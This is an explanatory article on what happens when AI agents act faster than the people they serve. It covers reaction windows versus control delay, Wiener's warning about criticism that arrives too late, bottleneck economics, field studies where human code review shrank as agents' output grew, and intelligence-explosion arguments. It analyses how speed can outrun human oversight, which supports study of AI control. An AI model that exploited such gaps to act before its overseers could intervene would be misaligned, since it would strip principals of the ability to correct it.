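# Effects of AI agents operating faster than the humans they act for

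## What makes an agent faster than the person it acts for

An AI agent is an AI system, in practice usually a large language model with access to software tools, that pursues a task over many steps and takes actions such as sending messages, running code or making payments. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. To delegate is to hand over a task with some authority to act, so that the agent can decide how to reach the principal's goal without a fresh instruction for every step. People have always delegated to assistants, brokers and lawyers, and economists have long studied what goes wrong when the two parties want or know different things. A human broker reads, thinks and types about as fast as the client does, but an AI agent can be many times faster and can carry on while the client sleeps. This difference affects how much work gets done and whether the principal can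 still correct an agent that has gone wrong.

The speed ratio is the time a person takes to do a task divided by the time the agent takes. If an accountant takes two hours to reconcile a set of accounts and an agent takes twenty minutes, the ratio is six. The reaction window is the time from the start of a harmful action until nobody can stop or undo it. The control delay is the time people need to notice a problem, decide what to do and bring the action to a stop. Intervention works only if the control delay is shorter than the reaction window.

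Suppose a clerk with wrong instructions takes an hour to send a batch of mistaken payments, which all become final when the last one is sent. The reaction window is sixty minutes, so a manager who needs ten minutes to notice, decide and phone the bank has fifty to spare. If an agent does the same job at a speed ratio of *s*, the window shrinks to 60/*s* minutes but the manager still needs ten, so at a ratio of six there is no time to spare. In general, if *H* is the window at human pace and *D* is the control delay, people can intervene in time only while *s* is smaller than *H*/*D*. This is true even if the agent is neither clever nor malicious. The formula leaves out external delays that keep the window open. If the bank holds every payment for a day before settling it, the manager has at least that day, however fast the agent is.

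### Four advantages under one word

"Faster" covers several advantages, each of which removes a different limit on the person. The most literal is that one agent can finish a task sooner than one person would, because the work no longer moves at the pace of human thinking, typing and looking things up. METR, a nonprofit, tests AI systems on software tasks and pays skilled people to do the same tasks for comparison. Its running set of measurements, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, reports that agents are "typically several times faster than humans" on the tasks they complete successfully. METR gives no exact number because the time varies so much with the agent's set-up and the company that runs the model. Much of the gain comes from taking fewer steps, because agents often write a program in one go where a person would write, test and correct it. Vendors also market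 speed itself. In November 2026 the AI commentator Zvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, recommending an "ultrafast" version of one of the company's new models.

A speed ratio that counts only the tasks an agent completes successfully overstates how much time the person saves. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's coding agents succeed on their own at 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. If an agent with that success rate works five times as fast as a person, it finishes a three-hour task in 36 minutes, but in 54% of cases the person then has to do the task anyway. The average time is 36 + 0.54 × 180, or about 133 minutes, which reduces the speed ratio from five to about 1.35, assuming the person spots every failure immediately.

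Agents can also get more done in a day because many copies can work at once. A person does one thing at a time, and hiring a colleague takes weeks, but a company can start a hundred copies of an agent as easily as one if it pays for the computing. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on OpenAI's figures, more than two thirds of the company's researchers were running at least four agents at once by mid-October, and over 10% were running at least sixteen. The agents put in 5.7 eight-hour "agent workdays" per researcher per day, or nearly 46 hours of work. A researcher who did nothing but supervise for eight hours could give each of those hours about ten and a half minutes. OpenAI reports that the median researcher's usage reached $2,400 a day at list prices.

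Running more copies of an agent saves time only when the work can be split into parts that can be done at the same time. METR considers a thousand one-hour mathematics problems to be a one-hour task done a thousand times, and a thousand agents could work on them in parallel. When debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes the next fault, the repairs must be done in order, however many copies are available.

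An agent that works no faster than a person can still get more done because it works continuously. Someone who works forty hours a week leaves 128 hours uncovered, so an agent working at the same pace all week would get through 4.2 times as much, without tiring. Monitoring is the obvious use. OpenAI puts its agents' success rate at 79% for monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce a model, against 25% for writing the software that runs a finished model. But working around the clock can also lengthen the control delay. If an agent goes wrong at two in the morning and the principal looks at seven, five hours have passed before anyone starts deciding what to do.

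Agents also communicate with one another faster than people do. A colleague typically needs over twelve minutes to read a 3,000-word handover note. A language model processes its input largely in parallel, so a second agent can start on the job within seconds. Reading, meeting and waiting for replies slow human groups more as they grow, since ten people form 45 pairs and a hundred people form 4,950. Agents avoid much of this delay, but they can also spread a wrong assumption through the whole group before the person they act for has opened the first message.

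Confusing these advantages leads to wrong estimates. Four agents with a speed ratio of five, working all 168 hours of the week instead of 40, could produce 5 × 4 × 4.2 = 84 times the output of one person, if the work can be divided, nothing fails and no agent has to wait for an answer. Any single task would still take a fifth of the human time. The speed ratio of five is therefore the relevant figure for a principal who wants to catch one bad payment before it leaves, while the 84-fold output matters to one who has to check the whole week's work by Friday.

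### Reading what the agents write

Language models produce text in tokens, fragments that average about three quarters of an English word. Real rates depend on the model and the hardware, but an agent writing 100 tokens a second would produce 4,500 words a minute. An adult reads silently at roughly 240 words a minute, so the agent would write about 19 times as fast as the person it acts for can read.

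Together, 1,000 such agents write 4.5 million words a minute. Keeping up would take 18,750 people reading without a pause. One person would need about 312 hours, close to eight working weeks, to read what the group writes in a minute.

The factor is proportional to the token rate. It is about 9 at 50 tokens a second and about 94 at 500. The person could keep pace with even one agent only if it slowed to about five tokens a second.

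The 19 compares the agent's writing with the person's reading, so it is not a speed ratio. It partly overstates the difficulty, because agents spend some of their time waiting for programs to run, and much of what they write is scratch work that nobody needs to see. But judging whether a contract or a piece of code is right takes longer than reading it, so the figure also understates the difficulty. A principal can ask for a one-page summary, but must then rely on that summary, which an agent usually wrote too.

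### What METR's time horizon measures

METR's 50% time horizon, which is often mistaken for a measure of agent speed, is the length of task, timed on human experts, at which an agent succeeds half the time. METR has skilled people do most of the tasks and averages their successful times. It runs each agent six times on every task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The calculation doesn't include the agent's own running time, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes or in five hours.

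The time a task takes a human is used here to measure its difficulty, though it is a slightly uneven measure. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recomputed the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Difficulty for the AI hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30, but it rose steadily outside that range. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

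Readings at the top of the scale have become imprecise. In early 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 measured about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that the interval is so wide because the test has few very long tasks, and METR had to estimate the human time for many of those instead of measuring it. In May, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, took the new reading as about 16 hours and objected to the alarm it caused. The objections, that 50% success is a low bar and that the tasks cover only software development, are fair but do not concern speed.

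*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's next update, published in November. It adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One of the new tasks was to design an AI evaluation. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, so working faster would not have helped on that task.

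The horizon does matter to a principal when combined with the speed ratio. The horizon is the length of task someone can hand over with an even chance of success, and the ratio determines how soon the work comes back. At a ratio of five, a sixteen-hour task comes back in a little over three hours, during which the agent has made two working days' worth of decisions.

### Wiener on criticism that comes too late

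Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines, saw the consequences for control long before AI agents existed. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejects the belief that people can redirect a machine at any time simply because they built it.

Wiener argues that machines can outdo people at a task without being more intelligent, because over a limited range of work they act far faster and more precisely. People may well eventually understand everything such a machine does, but possibly not until long after it has finished. So even if people can criticize the machine's actions in theory, their criticism may come too late to matter. Wiener compares this with a driver whose car hits the wall before he can react to what he sees and stop. Machines that learn increase this delay in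 understanding, because their operators no longer know the reasons for many of their moves. After ten to twenty hours of training, the checkers programs of his day could beat the people who wrote them.

Wiener argues that human control works by feedback, so a controller needs information as well as the power to act. He compares paralysis with locomotor ataxia, in which a patient can have sound muscles and motor nerves but be unable to stand because he cannot sense his body's position. Similarly, people who cannot keep pace with a machine's incoming data may have a working off-switch but not know when to use it.

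Wiener's bottle factory shows the same problem in a machine that isn't especially fast. The owner has programmed the factory for maximum output, and he may go bankrupt with a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have halted the line on any day in those six months. Almost all of the delay came from finding out that he needed to, so a faster switch would not have helped. Wiener expected trouble wherever two controllers work together on very different time scales, regardless of which one is faster.

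Wiener concludes that if people start a machine whose action is so fast and irrevocable that they lack the data to intervene before it is complete, they had better be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. That condition does not always hold. Some actions can be reversed with some loss, and a rule that halted the line whenever the warehouse was full would have worked at the factory's own pace, with nobody watching. Both remedies still depend on somebody having foreseen what could go wrong. Stating the purpose correctly is also still hard. Zvi complained that GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newest large model, solves extremely hard problems but struggles with what the user wanted it to do. That is one reviewer's judgement, but it describes the combination that worried Wiener.

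### The slow-motion thought experiment

In a more recent thought experiment, someone watches a film slowed down so far that the people in it look almost still, and is then asked to imagine a year in which AI systems all over the world decide and act ten million times faster than people. For those systems, the year would last ten million years, and people would seem about as active as plants. People who use the exercise say it persuades better than any single story of AI going wrong, because listeners tend to think of a remedy for that one story and stop worrying.

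The ten million figure comes from dividing the rate at which a transistor can switch, about a billion times a second, by the rate at which a nerve cell can fire, about a hundred times a second. This is a weak estimate of how fast an AI system thinks, because a model needs an enormous number of switching operations to produce one word. METR's "several times faster" is smaller by a factor of a million or more. Some defenders of the exercise accept a speed-up of one hundred and argue that its point still holds. They are partly right, because at that rate an agent can do an hour and forty minutes of human-speed work while its principal hesitates for a minute.

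A more serious objection is that a large gap in processing speed does not necessarily produce an equal gap in what a system can achieve, because physical processes do not speed up with it. Moving an object a hundred times faster takes ten thousand times the kinetic energy. If an AI system replaces the human operator who had to confirm each shot of a military drone, the wait for confirmation disappears, but the drone flies no faster. An agent that needs people's help also has to wait for their answers. Defenders reply that a fast system could talk to thousands of people at once, so no single slow answer would delay it much. This reply relies on the number of copies, and it works only for plans that do not depend on one particular person or machine.

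How reassuring the objection is depends on what the agent is acting on. Almost no physical process slows down work on files, bank transfers or share orders, which is how American share prices could plunge and largely recover within minutes in the flash crash of 2010. Other work involves a lot of waiting and is subject to Amdahl's law, the rule that the part of a job left at its old speed limits the gain for the whole. For example, the roughly 1,000 agent runs behind one of METR's time-horizon measurements should take about a day, so even infinitely fast agents would save only about a day. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks, because the infrastructure breaks, tasks need fixing and several people have to check the suspicious runs by hand.

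## How much a job speeds up when only part of it gets faster

The repairs and manual checks around METR's agent runs are a serial bottleneck, a part of a process that nobody can speed up or do in parallel. In 1967, the computer architect Gene Amdahl calculated how much such a part limits the speed of machines with many processors, and the same algebra applies to agents.

Suppose a job takes one unit of time and a share *p* of it can go *k* times faster. The rest still takes 1 − *p*, while the accelerated share now takes *p*/*k*. The overall speed-up *S* is the old time divided by the new:

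*S* = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*k*)

As *k* grows, *p*/*k* shrinks towards zero and *S* approaches 1/(1 − *p*).

Suppose a ten-day project has six days of drafting and calculation that agents can do, two days of decisions by people, and two days of waiting for outsiders to reply. At a speed ratio of 20, the agents finish their part in 0.3 days and the project takes 4.3 days, so *S* is about 2.3. Even infinitely fast agents would leave 4 days. Most of the possible saving comes at low ratios, since a ratio of five cuts the project to 5.2 days. Going from 20 to 40 saves only 0.15 days, whereas making the decisions in one day instead of two would save a full day. If failed tasks reduce a fivefold advantage to a ratio of 1.35, as in the earlier example, the project takes 8.4 days.

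People's decisions took up 20% of the original project and take up 47% of the shortened one, although nobody is deciding any more slowly.

Amdahl's formula assumes that the job stays the same size. Gustafson's law, a counterpart from 1988, covers the case where a principal uses fast agents to get more done in the same ten days. If decisions and waiting still take four days, agents that work 20 times as fast as a person can do 120 days' worth of human work in the other six. But 20 times as many contracts may need 20 times as many decisions, which would take forty days instead of two.

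### Does human effort grow with the task?

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, argues that the decisions do multiply. Liang treats a task as *E* separate decisions and adds up four kinds of human effort: specifying what the person wants, checking the results, correcting errors, and dividing the work into pieces that an agent can handle. A share *n* of the decisions is novel, which means that the agent cannot reliably predict what the person wants and the person has to spell it out. Checking, correcting and dividing each cost a constant average amount per decision, here *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃. So

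human effort = (*n* + *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃) × *E*

A task twice as large needs twice the human effort. A better agent makes the sum in the brackets smaller, but effort remains proportional to the size of the task unless every term in the sum falls to zero. Liang admits that this result essentially restates the assumption that each decision takes a constant amount of effort.

Liang's simulation assumes that specifying one decision takes a person one unit of effort and correcting one error takes two. If 30% of the decisions are novel, a person working with the weaker of two agents spends 0.84 units per decision. This falls to 0.36 with a more accurate agent that also catches 80% of its own errors. If 80% of the decisions are novel, a person with the weaker agent spends about 2 units per decision and would do better to work without it.

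The simulations cannot test the assumptions because they only carry them out. Liang cites outside support from a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025, in which 16 experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools on tasks from their own projects but believed they had been 20% faster. Liang attributes the slowdown to high novelty, but infers the novelty from the slowdown itself. The trial also used AI tools from early 2025. When METR tried a follow-up in 2026, the experiment became unreliable because developers refused to work without AI.

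The argument about correcting errors is stronger, because small error rates compound. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 36.6% chance of completing a hundred steps without a mistake. To keep the chance of an error-free stretch between checks at 80% or more, a person has to check this agent's work every 22 steps, so a task twice as long needs twice as many checks. At 99.9% reliability the person can wait 223 steps, about ten times as long, so the formula does not support Liang's further claim that better reliability reduces the checking only slowly. The effort of checking still grows in proportion to the size of the task, but it can be very small.

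Liang also lists the assumptions that the proportionality depends on. One is that people have to inspect the output themselves. If automatic tests or a proof checker can judge the result, checking takes the person almost no effort, however long the output is. In Liang's calculation for a task with 30% novelty, going from no automatic checks to complete ones cuts human effort from 0.37 to 0.08 units per decision. Some effort remains because the agent can learn from a failed test that its answer is wrong without learning what the person wanted. Where the test covers everything the person wants, as in optimising a chip design, Liang accepts that human effort need not grow with the task.

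So the disagreement is about how many jobs are like chip design. The instruction "Turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year" leaves out some of the principal's preferences, even though it seems complete and a bank statement would show whether the agent had succeeded. The principal discovers one of these preferences if the agent proposes an app that is legally doubtful or would collapse after six months. Liang expects larger projects to reveal more missing preferences.

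Liang thinks the prediction is most likely to fail if the agent learns during the task. For example, the chance of needing the person might fall to one in ten at the tenth decision, one in a hundred at the hundredth, and so on. A task of 1,000 decisions would then need about 7.5 answers from the person and a task of 2,000 about 8.2, compared with 300 and 600 if the chance stayed at 30%. Liang replies that no current system learns like this, because agents add new information to their working text without changing the underlying model. But a preference kept in the working text can also settle later decisions, which weakens this reply. Liang doesn't measure how quickly questions become less frequent. Even if they do, the person may still have to check an output that grows with the task.

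The remaining possibility is layered instructions, where a single instruction such as "Follow the house style" settles hundreds of small decisions. Liang maintains that effort would still grow almost as fast as the task, because a larger task has more branches and each needs instructions, but does not derive the rate. If effort grew as *E* to the power 0.7, for example, doubling the task would raise it by 62%. A principal who instructs only the top few layers gives the same number of instructions however much work lies below, provided the agent fills in the rest acceptably. That again depends on how well the agent can predict what the principal wants.

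Liang's equation is therefore more useful for identifying where humans spend effort than for proving that this effort must grow as fast as the task. Liang concedes that the prediction most likely to be wrong is that effort either grows in proportion to the task or stays constant, with nothing in between.

Adding people does not remove the limit either, because they have to coordinate their work. Liang calculates that a job of 5,000 decisions is done fastest by 100 people without AI. If agents multiply each person's output by ten, the fastest team has 18 people, because each has far more of the others' output to absorb. The time falls from 100 units to 55, so a tenfold gain for each person makes the job less than twice as fast. Liang assumed the coordination times behind these figures, and they would be lower if agents did some of the coordinating.

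### From one job to a whole economy

Economists approach the question with a production function, a formula that gives output from the quantities of the inputs. A common type has a constant elasticity of substitution, or CES. With *A* for agent work, *L* for human work and equal weights on the two, it is

*Y* = (½*A*^*r* + ½*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*)

The exponent *r* sets how easily one kind of work can replace the other, which economists usually express as the elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − *r*). If *r* is below zero, the two are complements, meaning that more of one is of little use without more of the other, as with lorries and drivers. If *r* is between zero and one, they are substitutes. Setting *r* to −1 and *L* to 1 turns the formula into *Y* = 1/(½ + ½/*A*), which is Amdahl's law with *p* equal to one half. Increasing agent work tenfold then multiplies output by 1.82, and unlimited agent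 work only doubles it.

The table shows how many times output rises for other exponents, if human work stays the same.

| Exponent *r* | Elasticity | 10 × agent work | 100 × agent work | Unlimited agent work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 1.82 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | 3.16 | 10 | no limit |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4.33 | 30.25 | no limit |

An economy can also raise the limit by moving workers to the tasks that still need a person. If the workers whom agents replace double the amount of human work done on those tasks, the limit in the second row rises from 2 to 4.

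Epoch AI, a research organisation, built these choices into a simulation, *GATE* (2025). Its model links investment in AI to computing power, computing power to the share of tasks that AI can do, and those tasks to economic output, part of which is reinvested in AI. Users can set how strongly AI and human work complement each other, how much computing power full automation would need, and whether displaced workers all move to the remaining tasks or all leave the labour force. They can also include an input in fixed supply, such as land, which could limit growth even after AI had taken over the labour. Because users choose the strength of the complementarity, a run of *GATE* shows what follows from their assumption about bottlenecks but doesn't test it. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the model uses a fixed set of tasks, although new ones may appear as automation proceeds.

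Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, asks what happens once no essential task needs a person. Restrepo calls work a bottleneck if output cannot grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of one more unit of it, also grows without limit. Energy production, logistics and decision-making may be examples. Other work, possibly including crafts and hospitality, is supplementary, meaning that the economy can keep growing while the amount of that work stays fixed and its price stays within bounds. Restrepo assumes that computers can do every kind of work with a finite amount of computation, and that the supply of computation grows without limit.

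Computers would then eventually take on all the bottleneck work. If they did only part of it, that part would keep growing while the part left to people did not, so it would always be worthwhile to move some computation to the scarce work. In the long run, human work simply adds to output, and each worker who competes with the machines contributes as much as the computation needed to replace them. People may still do some supplementary work, but their contribution is limited. Output grows at the same rate as computation, so the ceiling in the CES example no longer applies.

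Restrepo gives no date for this. The result also requires systems that need no human input or guidance. If the law or cautious principals require people to approve important decisions, no amount of computation can supply that approval, and Restrepo's first assumption fails.

Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, raises a similar objection about physical work, which tends to take far more computation than reasoning does. In Bara's example, mental and physical work have equal weight and an elasticity of one, and computation grows by about 22% a year. Computers take over the mental work after 11.5 years but the physical work only after 92. These times rest on rough guesses about how much computation robotics needs, and doubling the growth rate would halve both. In the decades between, the physical work slows growth without stopping it, and output grows about half as fast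 as computation. Whether a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense slows growth or stops it therefore depends on the elasticity.

### What faster coding has produced

Software is a good place to measure that elasticity because developers record each stage of their work. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, and followed both for 30 weeks. The tools were autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. Together, they raised the number of commits (saved bundles of changes) by about 180%, the number of projects developers worked on by 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions that users can install) by 30%.

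Comparing 180% with 30% slightly overstates the loss. Agents that work on their own cannot publish a release, so the 30% covers only the other tools, which raised commits by about 140%. The results also differed by product. Releases rose by 29% among users of Anthropic's Claude Code, but Demirer and colleagues found no detectable rise among users of the other two agents whose effect on releases they tested.

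The developers chose when to adopt the tools, and may have done so just as a busy period began. To check for this, the study applied the same method to a paid GitHub subscription without AI features and found no lasting effect. Adopting Docker, a programming tool without AI, was followed by a lasting 23% rise in commits, compared with 109% for the agents that work alongside developers. Busy periods therefore probably explain only a small part of the result.

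Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a chain of six stages, from lines of code to releases. Each stage combines the previous stage's output with new effort in a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. The autocomplete data fit best with an elasticity of 0.25 and a 75% weight on the previous stage's output. With those values, unlimited output from one stage raises the next stage's output by at most 59%. Applied across all five later stages, the formula implies that unlimited code would raise releases by only about 9%. Demirer and colleagues treat the exercise as suggestive, since it fits two numbers to five data points and assumes they are the same at every stage.

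*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests. A pull request is a set of code changes that a developer submits for checking before it joins the main program. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

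Not all of that increase is due to AI. Developers adopted the tools at different times, so He and colleagues could compare the change in each developer's output after adoption with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate an effect that grows with use. The company was also a favourable case, with unlimited tool budgets and many new projects. In code repositories created before 2022, the gain was about 12% and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

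The pressure moved to reviewers, because the company's pull requests grew to 3.1 times their earlier number while the number of people reviewing them grew only to 1.5 times. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The number of pull requests with a written comment still rose to about 1.7 times its earlier level, so careful human review grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. Most of the remaining growth went through silent approvals or automatic checks.

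Pull requests that the company labelled as AI-written took about 22% longer from start to finish than comparable ones, and the company-wide delay also increased. But the company had more work in progress at once and finished more each month, which is closer to Gustafson's case than to Amdahl's.

### Reorganising around the bottleneck

Those who expect larger gains reply that a bottleneck depends on how a firm arranges its work, and that managers will change the arrangement once the delays become serious enough. Changing it can produce larger gains. If agents with a speed ratio of 20 take over one of the two days of decisions in the ten-day project, the project takes 3.35 days instead of 4.3. If they take over both, it takes 2.4 days. Making the agents faster could not achieve either reduction on its own, so faster agents give a principal more reason to delegate the decisions as well.

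The company that He and colleagues studied did something like this. Automatic reviews covered about 19% of its pull requests at the start of the period and 84% at the end, and late in the period the company began to accept some changes with automatic approval alone. By April 2026 nearly a third of its pull requests had no human review, yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. This also conflicts with the six-stage model's assumption that AI output is worth nothing if nobody reviews it. The finding is fairly good evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but it is little evidence about slower damage, because He and colleagues had no data on defects, outages or how hard the code will be to maintain. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that in 224 organisations' open-source AI projects, human review also tends to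 decline as automation increases.

The GitHub data are consistent with this. Agents that work alongside developers raised releases by 20%, about twice the increase that the six-stage calculation allows even with unlimited code. Demirer and colleagues infer that agents also help at later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer, and that the bottleneck is moving later in the chain. An agent that helps near the end of the chain can increase releases more than one that writes code much faster, because fewer human stages follow to limit the gain.

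How quickly firms can reorganise is less clear. At the company with the doubling target, output rose by about 12% when a developer first used AI and doubled only after some nine months of use. He et al. compare this with the computers that firms bought from the 1970s to the 1990s, which brought benefits only after firms had changed their workflows and skills. Demirer et al. also found gains that grew over time, but attribute them mainly to better models. Among early users of Claude Code, the effect jumped when Anthropic released a stronger model, while it did not grow among early users of autocomplete, whose model stayed the same. The two explanations can't be separated using the company data, because each new model arrived while use was already climbing steeply. If the gains depend on experience and reorganisation, a firm has to go through months of adjustment to get them, but if they depend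 on better models, they could arrive with the next release.

Outside the firm, the next bottleneck may be its customers. The number of new iPhone apps rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 a month before mid-2025 to around 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Many of the extra apps may be poor, or people may not be able to find and try new apps any faster than before. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell these two explanations apart.

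## The pace of research and invention

An app needs customers with time to try it, but a better way of building AI can be used immediately in further AI research. Agents that do research could therefore speed up their own improvement as well as work in other fields. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI systems able to replace human researchers would probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years, whether or not AI speeds up its own improvement. They reason that once AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires, research effort will grow far faster than the number of human researchers could, and technological progress will speed up as a result.

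They expect AI to match human researchers within two decades and think this could happen in well under one. Their main evidence is the speed of past gains. On a test of PhD-level science questions, for example, the best systems went from slightly better than guessing to better than experts in 18 months. They concede that such tests set self-contained problems, whereas researchers have to choose which direction to pursue and may wait days for a result.

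The growth in effort comes from two trends. They estimate that the computing needed to run a model of a given ability falls about tenfold a year, and that the computing available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends allow 25 times as many copies to run each year, while the number of human researchers grows by about 4%. The argument holds even if growth is slower. In their cautious scenario, the largest training runs stop growing just as AI matches human researchers, and both trends slow. Research effort still grows fivefold a year, or nearly ten-million-fold over the decade.

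Running more copies of an AI may not be equivalent to adding more researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that in the standard growth model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. On that assumption, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. MacAskill and Moorhouse avoid part of this problem by starting their count only once AI can do almost all research work, so that each extra copy is a competent researcher.

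The last step allows for diminishing returns, because researchers find the easy ideas first and people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. With both effects included, effort has to grow at least 600-fold in the decade, or almost double every year. A simpler calculation gives a similar answer. At 4% growth, a century of research adds up to about 1,260 times this year's effort, while effort that doubled every year would add up to about 1,480 times in ten years. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, so only duplication affects the comparison. If doubling the effort made research only 41% faster, effort would have to grow about 25,000-fold, which is still far below ten million. Diminishing returns therefore do not defeat the argument, as long as research consists only of thinking.

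### Discoveries speed up but deliberation does not

To show what such a decade could be like, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 packed into the ten years after 1925. Astronauts walk on the Moon in mid-1929. The first atomic bomb test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to respond to the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and far riskier.

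The danger comes from asymmetric acceleration, in which discoveries speed up while human thought, learning and institutions do not. If people sped up equally, the same events would just happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare asymmetric acceleration to a century of ordinary technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If technology advanced ten times faster, a parliament that needs two years to pass a law would face twenty years' worth of new technology in that time.

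The missile crisis is a weaker example of this than the bomb. People spend much of a crisis deliberating, and faster research doesn't shorten that time unless it also produces faster weapons. It would more likely confront governments with several crises at once, when they can handle only one or two. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that AI advisers could help a great deal, but they expect the speed of human brains and the fixed schedules of institutions to keep limiting good decisions.

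### Experiments, trials and equipment

Research also needs experiments, and some take a fixed time. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for this by requiring ten times more growth in effort, about 10,000-fold in all, and their cautious scenario still exceeds that a thousand times over. But the factor of ten is a guess, and it assumes that more thinking can make up for the limits on experiments. If thinking and experiments are complements, like agent work and human work in the earlier production function, a shortage of experiments limits progress regardless of the amount of thinking.

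One reply to the claim that the slowest field limits overall progress is that overall progress depends on the average field. If half of all progress came from fields moving 19 times as fast and half from fields that had not sped up at all, the average would be ten times as fast. The arithmetic is correct, but if medicine were one of the fields that had not sped up, someone waiting for a new medicine would still get only ten years' worth of medical progress in ten years.

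The other reply is that researchers with unlimited time to think would choose much better experiments, reuse old data and replace some experiments with simulations. Suppose a drug trial takes seven years and one candidate in ten succeeds. If better selection raised that to one in two, the same number of trials would produce five times as many medicines, although none of them would arrive sooner. A fixed delay therefore limits the speed of a single project much more than it limits the output of a whole field.

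Experiments are slow in AI research too, because testing a new training method takes a lot of computing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. A laboratory that adds a thousand AI researchers but no computers may only get a longer queue of experiments. Some better algorithms also help only in larger training runs, so a laboratory that stopped adding computers might get little from them.

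### What self-sustaining acceleration requires

Using AI to improve AI research could overcome some of these limits if the feedback is strong enough. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and adds, "We are not there yet." Cunningham and colleagues prefer to ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up even with a fixed number of computers and human researchers. Full automation does not guarantee this, because each round of improvements may be harder to find than the last.

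The condition is that each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of progress. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed set of computers, and their software has just taken a year to double in efficiency, so that the same computers can run twice as many AI researchers. Let *r* be the number of times efficiency doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. The next doubling then requires 2^(1/*r*) times as much research, shared among twice as many researchers, and ignoring duplication it takes

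2^(1/*r* − 1) years

If *r* is 2, the next doubling takes about 8.5 months and the one after that about six. If *r* is 1, every doubling takes a year. If *r* is 0.5, the next doubling takes two years and the one after that four, so full automation produces a burst of progress that fades. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate from past gains in software that the chance of accelerating progress is roughly even.

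Cunningham and colleagues break the loop into quantities that a laboratory could measure. They use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many AI benchmarks. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and research effort and algorithmic efficiency have recently grown at about the same rate. The loop therefore sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points at least doubles research effort, which is about 15% more effort per point.

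Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Anthropic's public models gained 16 points between February 2025 and mid-2026, and by spring 2026 its engineers said in a survey that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, which would put the loop even further below the threshold. But 9% is an average over the period, and they believe the effect of each point is growing.

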